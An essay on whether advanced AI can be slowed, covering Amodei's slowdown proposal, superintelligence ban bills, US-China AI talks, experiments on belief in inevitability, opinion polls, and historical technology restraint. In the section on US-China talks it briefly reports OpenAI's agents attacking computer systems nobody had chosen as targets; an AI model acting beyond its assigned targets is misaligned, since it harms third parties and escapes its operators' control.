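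Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the dangers of commercial competition but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since laws affect which uses of a technology make money. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a slowdown that kept every company in its present place would benefit the leader.

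A rule can be good even if it benefits a company. Karpf's objection is strongest against the second step of Amodei's plan if the companies choose the limits themselves, because they could set limits that new competitors can't meet. An agency that answered to voters could set the same limits and arouse less suspicion, provided the companies didn't capture it.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how large a lead would matter, in which abilities, and for how long, since a slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. He also asks how China would react if America seemed about to gain an overwhelming advantage, and why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful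 enough to make everything else irrelevant.

In its paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient in advanced AI, and mainly need to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. If the lead is as substantial as Anthropic believes, America has some time for caution, which weakens the claim that any delay would be fatal.

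### Bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Technology and Society treats Sanders as a determinist, but he evidently thought laws could restrict AI.

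In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has also put forward a bill. Bills from individual members rarely become law there without the government's support. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, a leading developer with its headquarters in London, but Google could move much of the work to California. The American bill would cover more of the leading companies and have a larger effect.

One objection to a ban is that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough for a criminal court. Legislators can't wait until the system exists, so they have to prohibit traits that might lead to it, and existing products may share some of these. The libertarian magazine Reason made this complaint in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Supporters could answer by letting an agency update the list of prohibited traits, as governments do with dangerous drugs,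 although this would give the agency a great deal of power over the industry.

Opponents also worry about what happens when a ban ends. If available computing power doubles every year, developers who return after three years will have eight times as much as when they stopped. They might then make progress in months that the ban was meant to spread over years. A ban that also limited the supply of chips would avoid much of this problem, but it would hold back many harmless uses of computers too.

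The objection that a ban would delay AI's benefits is harder to answer. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of a narrow ban reply that systems well short of superintelligence can do medical research. Nobody knows whether those systems can do it as quickly, and a ban on "precursor" traits might cover some of the most useful ones.

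A ban in one country would not stop developers in another, and opponents fear those developers would take the lead in AI. This is a serious objection to a permanent national ban with no plan for other countries. It is weaker against a law that would take effect only when rival countries adopted similar ones, or one that a government offered to suspend if talks failed.

In November Casar, who supported banning superintelligence, called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. The same month Amodei, who headed a company trying to build powerful AI, listed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for a law. Their proposals had nearly the same target, but they disagreed about pausing advanced development. Casar had sponsored a pause, while Amodei continued to call pausing infeasible and undesirable, citing the benefits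 of AI, his belief that people can build it safely, and the danger of authoritarian states getting there first.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on one limit on AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi said that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about incidents.

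*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) says the summit produced few breakthroughs. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI might threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese government text that calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

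Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent, who had said China would not pause, now said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

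These talks show that the two governments are capable of at least some cooperation on AI. But the race argument usually needs only the claim that neither country will accept limits on what it builds, or that each would secretly break them. The talks tested neither claim, because the governments announced no such limits.

A channel for explaining AI incidents is one of the easiest things for rival governments to agree on. If American AI agents attacked Chinese computers by mistake, as OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had chosen as targets, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. Both governments would want a quick explanation, even while they raced each other. A limit on AI training is harder to agree on because each side could gain by cheating. Governments have sometimes verified limits on weapons such as missiles, but inspectors checking a training limit would have to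 detect computations.

The channel could still make a later agreement easier. Officials who exchange reports about small incidents learn whether the other side tells the truth, and they might discover a shared danger that neither would have admitted in public. But leaders might treat the meetings as a substitute for limits. One government would better test the premise that rivals can't coordinate by offering a specific, verifiable limit and seeing whether the other accepts it.

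### Signs of a slowdown

It is still unclear whether any company has slowed the development of its models. OpenAI delayed the launch of Astra in September, but a company can postpone a launch while it trains the next model at full speed. Basu notes that OpenAI also announced new products that month designed to make AI more capable and independent. In November, OpenAI released an improved version of Astra. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who can verify whether a company has slowed development but don't cause it to do so.

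Publicly visible AI progress has not slowed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In June Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months. In November METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The difference is too small to show an acceleration, and much of the work on the models METR tested predates Amodei's call for a slowdown.

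A real slowdown could also fail to show up in such figures. If the doubling time fell from four months to 3.6, the yearly increase would rise from eightfold to about tenfold, and outsiders would see progress speed up. But if AI's help with research would otherwise have cut the doubling time to three months, the yearly increase would have been sixteenfold, so developers would have held progress back considerably. Amodei warned that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan.

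Detecting a slowdown requires knowing when companies started their largest training runs, how much computing power those runs used, and how long the companies held back finished models for safety work. It also requires the companies' earlier plans for comparison. Evaluators embedded in the companies are well placed to provide this information, if the companies let them publish it.

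## Experiments and surveys on belief in inevitability

Politicians, executives and investors have often told the public that nobody can stop AI. If hearing this makes people give up on regulation, the claim affects politics even if it is false. Psychologists have two theories that make opposite predictions about how people respond to such claims.

Rationalisation means that people come to like, or at least mind less, whatever they expect to happen anyway. Reactance means that people value a choice more, and resist, when they feel somebody is taking it away from them. A clerk who hears that AI is certain to transform her office might decide that it won't be so bad, or she might get angry and support a ban. She might also become resigned, disliking AI as much as before but seeing no point in a law that she expects to fail.

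### Elections and tuition fees

People tend to rate likely events as desirable. In a study of the 1980 US presidential election, the correlation between expecting a candidate to win and preferring him was 0.51, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. But wishful thinking could produce the same pattern, because people may expect what they want to happen. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) therefore changed people's expectations and measured whether their preferences changed too, in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*.

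In the week before the presidential election of 7 November 2000, researchers surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, attributed to a group of experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from Al Gore winning by 51 to 43 per cent to George W. Bush winning by the same margin. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a scale from 1 to 9.

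Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher the more likely each seemed to win (p < .001 for both, so chance alone would very rarely produce such strong trends). Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They also rated Bush higher as his chances rose, but this trend narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = .07). People who supported neither party showed no such pattern, which suggests that people rationalise only outcomes they care about.

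People can also infer their neighbours' preferences from a forecast of votes, so some participants may have followed the majority. Kay and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by having 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a large or small change in tuition fees. Students found a large change more desirable when it seemed more likely, whether fees were going up or down. The likelihood of a small change did not affect how desirable they found it.

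The students always preferred a fee cut, however, and a likely increase only seemed less bad to them than an unlikely one. The claims they read were also much weaker than the claim that AI is inevitable. When a separate group of 183 students rated how likely the changes were on a nine-point scale, the average was only 6.00 in the 80 per cent version, compared with 4.26 in the 20 per cent version.

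### Certain laws and nearly certain laws

In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) compared how people respond to a law that is certain to take effect and one that probably will. They told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group learned nothing more. The other students also read that their government had decided to lower the limits. Some read that the law would definitely take effect, and others that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would.

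Compared with the control group, students facing a law that was certain to take effect viewed lower speed limits more favourably (a standardised effect of 0.26, p = .04), while those facing a law that would only probably take effect viewed them less favourably (−0.18, p = .06). Both differences came from frequent drivers, among whom the effects were 0.41 and −0.40.

A second experiment asked 258 American adults about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who expected the ban to be certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than people in the control group did. Those who expected it to be only probable said it mattered more, with similar responses whether the chance of officials voting against the ban was "quite small" or reasonable. Americans who read about the same ban in India showed neither response, which makes it less likely that participants were simply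 treating a government's certainty as a sign that the law was good.

If people respond to AI the same way, telling them that it is almost certain could provoke resistance, while telling them that it is completely certain would reduce it. Laurin and colleagues also thought that how final people believe a restriction to be probably matters more than how final it is. Someone who hears that AI is unstoppable may also hear that members of Congress want to ban superintelligence, and conclude that the matter is still open.

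These results are hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, in which students minded a fee increase less when it was 80 per cent likely, even though it wasn't certain. Perhaps a fee increase feels different from a ban on something people do. Losing a job to AI might feel like either, so it isn't clear which experiment better predicts how people would react.

The speed-limit experiment had about 25 students in each group, so it could reliably detect only large effects, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. Nobody seems to have published a larger direct replication, and related work gives mixed support. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when their attention wasn't drawn to the restriction, or when it was but they had little mental capacity to spare. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*,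 about 110 people considered either a voluntary environmental scheme or one of two compulsory versions. The compulsory versions didn't produce significantly more reactance, although average reactance was higher.

Rationalisation research also draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. *When replication fails* (2024) discusses the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat one of that theory's classic experiments. The theory predicts that people who argue against their own opinion will move towards the view they defended. The failure weakens one of the foundations of Kay and colleagues' work, but it doesn't refute their results, which concern events that participants had no part in causing.

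### After a policy takes effect

Outside the laboratory, Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) compared attitudes just before and just after three changes that people already expected. San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after the city banned sales of plastic water bottles were more favourable to the ban than those surveyed on the Tuesday before it. Americans became more positive about Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his 2017 inauguration. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony.

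Laurin surveyed smokers in Ontario about a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. After the ban began, they recalled having done less of their smoking in those places than they had reported earlier. They seem to have revised their memories to make the ban feel like a smaller loss, which is not the same as approving of it.

Laurin didn't randomly assign people to answer before or after, so news coverage could explain some of the differences. The size of the shift in opinion also varies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but that attitudes moved less after the Court legalised same-sex marriage.

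Laurin's studies suggest that people may accept AI more readily once they live with it than when they only hear that it is coming. There is little sign of this so far. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey of 11 American adults a day, in which average support for further AI development fell even as chatbots spread. This may not contradict Laurin's findings, because a smoking ban starts on a known date, whereas each new AI model gives people another change to expect.

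### Experiments with messages about AI

Several experiments show that a short message can change what people want governments to do about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment. The positive information lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more willing to support a complete stop to AI development. Without that information, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported a complete stop.

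A warning's effect also depends on which risk it describes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children were the most likely to move them to action. Messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group.

None of these experiments varied whether participants were told that people could stop AI. Three online experiments by the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, came closer. *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the experiments, which ran between July 2022 and March 2023 with 7,867 US adults. Participants read either a short message about AI or nothing, then answered questions about regulation and rated how strongly they agreed that society could realistically make AI less biased.

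In one question, participants rated how much they supported "halting the use and development of AI for existing companies" until an independent assessment had resolved all concerns. The messages covered bias, fairness and who was responsible for AI, and several included calls to action. No group read that AI was inevitable.

The institute did find that describing the people who choose AI's data, program it and interpret its results reduced the mistaken belief that AI doesn't need humans to function. But that belief is about how existing software works, and someone who understands that engineers build AI could still think nobody can stop them.

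The institute's later toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises campaigners to distinguish AI from human intelligence because this "reduces fatalism and fear". The evidence in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is thinner than that advice suggests. After reading a definition that said AI isn't conscious, people in interviews and in focus groups with 36 members in total went from describing AI as an outside force taking over society to describing it as something humans control. In early survey tests, the definition made people less likely to think of AI as conscious, which is not a measure of fatalism.

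Other studies measure opinions on regulation for different purposes. In its first experiment, with 274 Americans, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) varied how independently an imaginary AI assistant acted, then measured support for bans. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, mainly about their knowledge of AI and their beliefs about its economic effects. The registry entry for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) describes a June 2026 experiment that used videos about AI and an index of support for regulating it, but gives no results.

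In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, reported a partial test of the argument that rules would hold back innovation. Americans of both parties were receptive to the argument, but majorities of both still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. People can evidently find an objection reasonable without thinking it decisive, though the result doesn't show how much the argument reduced support.

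### An experiment that would isolate inevitability

Researchers could randomly divide people into four groups and give them the same description of advanced AI, including its benefits, dangers and expected date. The first group would read nothing else. The second would also read that companies will build the technology whatever governments decide, the third that companies will build it unless governments act, and the fourth that China will build it first if America slows down.

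The most useful comparison is between the message that AI is coming "whatever governments decide" and the message that it is coming "unless governments act". Both say that AI is on its way, so any difference in the answers would come from the claim that governments can't prevent it. The message about China would separately test the argument about an AI race.

Researchers should ask participants how good or bad they think advanced AI would be and, separately, whether they support safety tests, a slowdown or a ban. Without both questions, researchers couldn't distinguish people who had come to view AI more favorably from people who had given up on opposing it.

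| Response to the inevitability claim | Approval of AI | Support for slowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | Rises | Falls |
| Reactance | Falls | Rises |
| Resignation | Stays the same | Falls |

The questionnaire should end by asking whether a law could work, to check that participants believed what they had read. It should also record how much AI might affect them personally, since Kay and Laurin found the strongest responses among people with something at stake. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night, might react differently from a retired driver.

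If 70 per cent of people support a slowdown when they read that governments can act, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 65 per cent at the usual standard of significance. The FrameWorks Institute recruited more people than that. A follow-up a month later would show whether the effect lasted. Further versions could attribute the claim to an AI executive or an independent scientist.

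### What Americans want

In a September survey, published the following month as AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent that its pace was "about right" and 8 per cent that it was "too slow". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

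Amodei's call for a slowdown that September may have influenced some answers, but support for regulation was already high. In January, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that most of the almost 6,200 Americans surveyed favoured strong rules. The survey concentrated on six states, five of them Republican, so Democratic voters alone can't explain the result.

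The race argument seems to have limited appeal. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. However, respondents could call every goal important, so they did not have to say how much of America's lead they would give up for safety.

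The answer options in a survey can change the apparent size of a majority. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which only 48.9 per cent of Americans said that AI's pace was too fast. But 18.6 per cent chose "Not sure", an option that AP-NORC seems not to have offered. Excluding those respondents raises the 2023 figure to 60 per cent, so opinion may have changed much less by 2026 than it appears from the headline numbers.

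In the same 2023 survey, 71.0 per cent agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." At least 22 per cent of respondents therefore supported slowing AI without saying that it was moving too fast. Some may have wanted to be cautious, but people also tend to agree with survey statements.

### What Americans expect

None of these questions measures whether respondents think anyone could slow AI down. A person who says that AI is moving too fast may believe that Congress could slow it, or may think its pace is unavoidable. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used 2023 data from 1,099 Americans to study who supports slowdowns and bans. It examined their trust in government, companies and AI, and the risks they saw, but not whether they thought a slowdown was possible.

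A pollster could ask separately whether governments could slow the development of advanced AI if they tried, and whether they should try. Someone who answers no to the first question and yes to the second wants governments to try something she expects to fail, perhaps because she thinks even a small chance of success is worth taking.

Even these answers wouldn't show how inevitability claims had affected public opinion. People who expect advanced AI and want it slowed may have rejected the claim that nobody can stop it, accepted the claim but still wanted AI slowed, or never heard it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 78 per cent of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but that figure includes people who had heard only about chatbots and homework.

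A pollster might also find that people who think AI is unstoppable are less likely to support regulation. The belief could have discouraged them, or people who already liked AI could have been happy to believe nobody could stop it. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help show which came first. Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026 and necessary in September. Researchers who had interviewed the same people in both months could have checked whether those who noticed his change of mind became more hopeful about regulation.

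## Technologies once called unstoppable

People who say that nobody can stop AI often point to history. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes a common version of the argument, which compares AI's sceptics to the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and power looms had replaced most hand weavers by about 1850. But someone arguing the opposite could cite the nuclear-powered bomber, on which the United States spent fifteen years and about $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961.

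Technology looks harder to stop than it is because successful inventions such as the power loom are far better known than abandoned ones such as the nuclear-powered bomber. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas adds that people often assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He has counted about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology, though he says many need much more investigation. Some have little to do with restraint. Nobody introduced the flying shuttle until 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the mills.

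A shorter list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, separates three cases that its researchers have investigated from about a dozen that only look plausible. Researchers who look for examples of restraint will find them, just as Barnett and colleagues found examples of failed restraint in the printing press and encryption. A fairer comparison uses cases in which someone made a forecast, or a government imposed a control, before anyone knew the result. Even these cases can't show how often restraint works, because people seldom record forecasts about technologies they consider unimportant.

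### Controls that failed

Britain's Parliament began to ban exports of textile machinery in 1774, and it already forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 having memorized the machine designs. By the end of 1790 he had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island. About a decade later, Lieven Bauwens smuggled spinning machines to Ghent. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and dropped the machinery ban in 1843. The ban failed, as Barnett and colleagues say, though it may have given British manufacturers a few more years with little foreign competition.

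The US government tried to limit exports of strong encryption software, which it classed as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters got around the export rules by printing the program's code as a book, which they could legally send abroad, and scanning it in Europe. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities unlock them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip without giving the authorities a working key, and few people bought it. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the export restrictions.

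The controls weakened encryption while they were in force and for years afterward. American companies sold software abroad with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and in 1995 a French student took eight days to break one. A 128-bit key allows about 300 trillion trillion times as many combinations. As late as 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted weak keys left over from the export rules, so attackers could read traffic that users thought was secure.

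The British and American governments were both trying to stop people from copying something that already existed, and a single person could carry the design in his head or in a book. The essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than the spread of an existing technology. Inventing a technology takes capital, skilled people and a society that encourages innovation, while someone copying it already has a design and knows that it works.

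Nobody seriously tried to stop electricity, and it spread almost everywhere, but at very different speeds. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American city homes had it but only about one in ten farms, because power companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. The federal government began lending money to farmers' cooperatives, and most farms had power by the early 1950s. In the Soviet Union, officials rejected OGAS, a plan for a national computer network and one of Maas's cases. Their decision kept the network from Soviet citizens, but they had no power over engineers in California, and the internet still spread around the world.

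### Forecasts that were too high

Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He feared a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There were six or seven by 1975, depending on whether India's single test counts, and there are nine today.

Official forecasts for nuclear power were even less accurate. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, or roughly 1,000 large reactors. Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that capacity was 99 gigawatts in 1994, and that utilities had completed none of the reactors they ordered after 1973. Capacity had hardly changed by 2000.

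The forecasters assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing as it had before. The historian Daniel Pope reports in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* that growth slowed in the 1970s from more than 7 per cent a year to about 4 per cent. From 1972 to 2000, demand would have multiplied by 6.6 at 7 per cent a year and by 3 at 4 per cent. Slower growth would therefore explain a forecast that was too high by a factor of about two, but this one was too high by a factor of at least eight.

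Costs explain much of the rest. American companies never settled on a standard nuclear reactor design, and they often began building before they had finished the engineering. In the Pacific Northwest, planners forecast in 1968 that the region would need 20 large new power plants by 1990, most of them nuclear. A group of public utilities started five reactors and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the original cost estimate. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. The forecast didn't come true, even though the utilities had believed it and invested accordingly.

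Public opposition and safety rules added to the costs, but writers disagree about whether the rules were reasonable. Pope says most studies have found them largely justified. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in construction costs to safety oversight and calls public support for the system gravely mistaken.

French governments built reactors while American utilities were cancelling them, and nuclear power has supplied most of France's electricity since the 1980s. Bodanski (2004), in *Nuclear Power Development*, lists several possible reasons. France had little coal or oil, one company built the reactors and one utility ran them, and opponents had few ways to block a project through local government or the courts. The contrast supports what Barnett and colleagues say about substitutes, since Americans could burn coal and gas instead.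 It also shows that two rich democracies used the same reactor technology very differently.

In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but their economics were weak from the start. Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom made it unwelcome over land. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the government banned civilian supersonic flights over the United States. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde, and they retired it in 2003. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban, so supersonic airliners may return.

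| Technology | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | Critics of Britain's export ban said foreigners would obtain the machines anyway | They did, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1843 |
| Strong encryption | Campaigners in the 1990s said export controls could not contain it | The US government dropped most controls in 2000 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kennedy in 1963: perhaps 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 | Six or seven by 1975, nine in 2026 |
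| US nuclear power | Atomic Energy Commission in 1972: 825 to 1,500 gigawatts by 2000 | About 100 gigawatts |
| Supersonic airliners | Federal Aviation Administration in the 1960s: a market for 500 by 1990 | Two airlines flew 14 Concordes |
| Human cloning | Two fertility doctors in 2001: a cloned baby within about two years | No confirmed birth |

### Nuclear weapons

Kennedy's warning was conditional. He said nuclear weapons could spread "by 1970, unless we are successful", and he used the warning to argue for a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed one in August 1963. Fewer countries built nuclear weapons than he had warned, but the warning was meant to change the outcome, and nobody can tell how many would have built them if governments had done nothing.

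Maas estimates that between 31 and 38 states started or considered a nuclear weapons programme. If that range includes all nine of today's nuclear states, then 22 to 29 states, or about three-quarters, ended up without a lasting arsenal. Some of these governments only studied the idea, so the proportion overstates how many came close to building a bomb.

Sweden, South Korea and South Africa ended their nuclear weapons programs for different reasons. Swedish commanders wanted about 100 bombs to use against a Soviet invasion, but the project would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, and it split the governing party. Sweden gave it up in the 1960s. South Korea began work in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops, and stopped when the Americans threatened to end the alliance. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990,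 as the wars on its borders ended and white rule neared its end.

Nuclear weapons were easier to limit because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. More than 80 per cent of US spending on the wartime bomb project went to the plants that produced them. Such plants are large and need specialised equipment, so foreign governments can look for them and suppliers can refuse to sell the parts.

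Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Its inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, and leave seals and cameras behind. They try to notice within a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, which they treat as roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. But they mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and after the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. Many countries have since let them visit more places and test dust for traces of nuclear work. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

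The inspections are cheap, at a little over €150 million a year, but enforcement has required far more. The United States promised to defend dozens of allies, governments imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran, and American and British leaders justified invading Iraq in 2003 largely by citing weapons Iraq no longer had. Restraint may also have left some countries less secure. In the 1990s, Ukraine sent the warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union to Russia in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia later invaded. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so it is uncertain whether keeping them would have protected it.

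These arrangements are weakening. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the nuclear states hold 12,187 warheads and finds that they are modernising their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and in May a third consecutive review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed statement. Several European governments want closer protection from French or British weapons. If more allies stop trusting American promises, some may reconsider their decisions not to build the bomb.

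### Human cloning

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Four years later two fertility doctors, Panayiotis Zavos and Severino Antinori, said they would produce a cloned human baby within about two years. Zavos said the genie was out of the bottle and that responsible doctors had better do it first. Altman later made a similar argument about AI and Google.

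Few people wanted human cloning. Some infertile couples and bereaved parents were interested, as was a small religious sect, but no army or large company had a use for a cloned baby. Most infertile couples could choose fertility treatment, donated eggs or sperm, or adoption instead.

Cloning was also dangerous. The Scottish team made 277 attempts to get one lamb, and many cloned animals die before birth or soon after. Monkeys, which are much closer to humans, were harder to clone. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Almost no doctor would accept similar odds when treating women.

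Many countries banned human reproductive cloning, and Britain set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against it in 2001. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but the United States and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, and the talks produced only a non-binding declaration in 2005. The restraint on reproductive cloning has lasted almost three decades, even though there is no treaty and Congress has never passed a national ban in the United States, which has the most biotechnology companies.

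Nobody inspects the world's laboratories for cloned embryos, so someone could have cloned a human in secret. To prevent cloning, governments rely on licensing fertility clinics, and scientists rely on their colleagues' disapproval. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian sect, claimed a cloned birth in December 2002 but never supplied DNA to prove it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, although scientists widely agreed that nobody should do so yet. A court sent him to prison for three years, but only after the girls were born.

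Restraint on human cloning did little harm. Some medical research on cloned embryos lost funding or became illegal, but in 2006 Japanese researchers found a way to turn ordinary cells into ones similar to embryonic stem cells, which reduced the need for cloned embryos. Companies still clone cattle, horses and pets.

Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that cloning is weak evidence about technologies with quick advantages. If a government had cloned a brilliant scientist in 1998, the clone would be 28 today and might not want to be a scientist. The monkey experiments weaken the example further, because people can hardly claim credit for resisting human cloning when doctors have never known how to do it safely.

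### A ban that the Soviet Union broke

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in institutes whose official purpose was civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned much more after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

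The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, and weapons work was easy to disguise because growing germs for a vaccine takes much the same equipment as growing them for a weapon. Governments later negotiated over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose companies' secrets.

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty banning them existed. President Nixon gave up little, since germs were unreliable weapons and he already had nuclear ones. Soviet leaders would also have given up little, but they broke the ban anyway. A country can therefore break a ban even when it has a good substitute for the forbidden weapon, if its leaders expect to escape detection or suspect that the other side is cheating.

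### Conditions for restraint

Substitutes make restraint easier, as they did for American electricity companies and for South Korea, which American forces continued to protect. They also helped keep some enormous weapons from being built. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to design a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city.

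Restraint is also easier when a technology's advantage is smaller, slower to arrive, or shared widely. A new weapon benefits the state that builds it, whereas cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everybody, including people who paid nothing towards the reactor.

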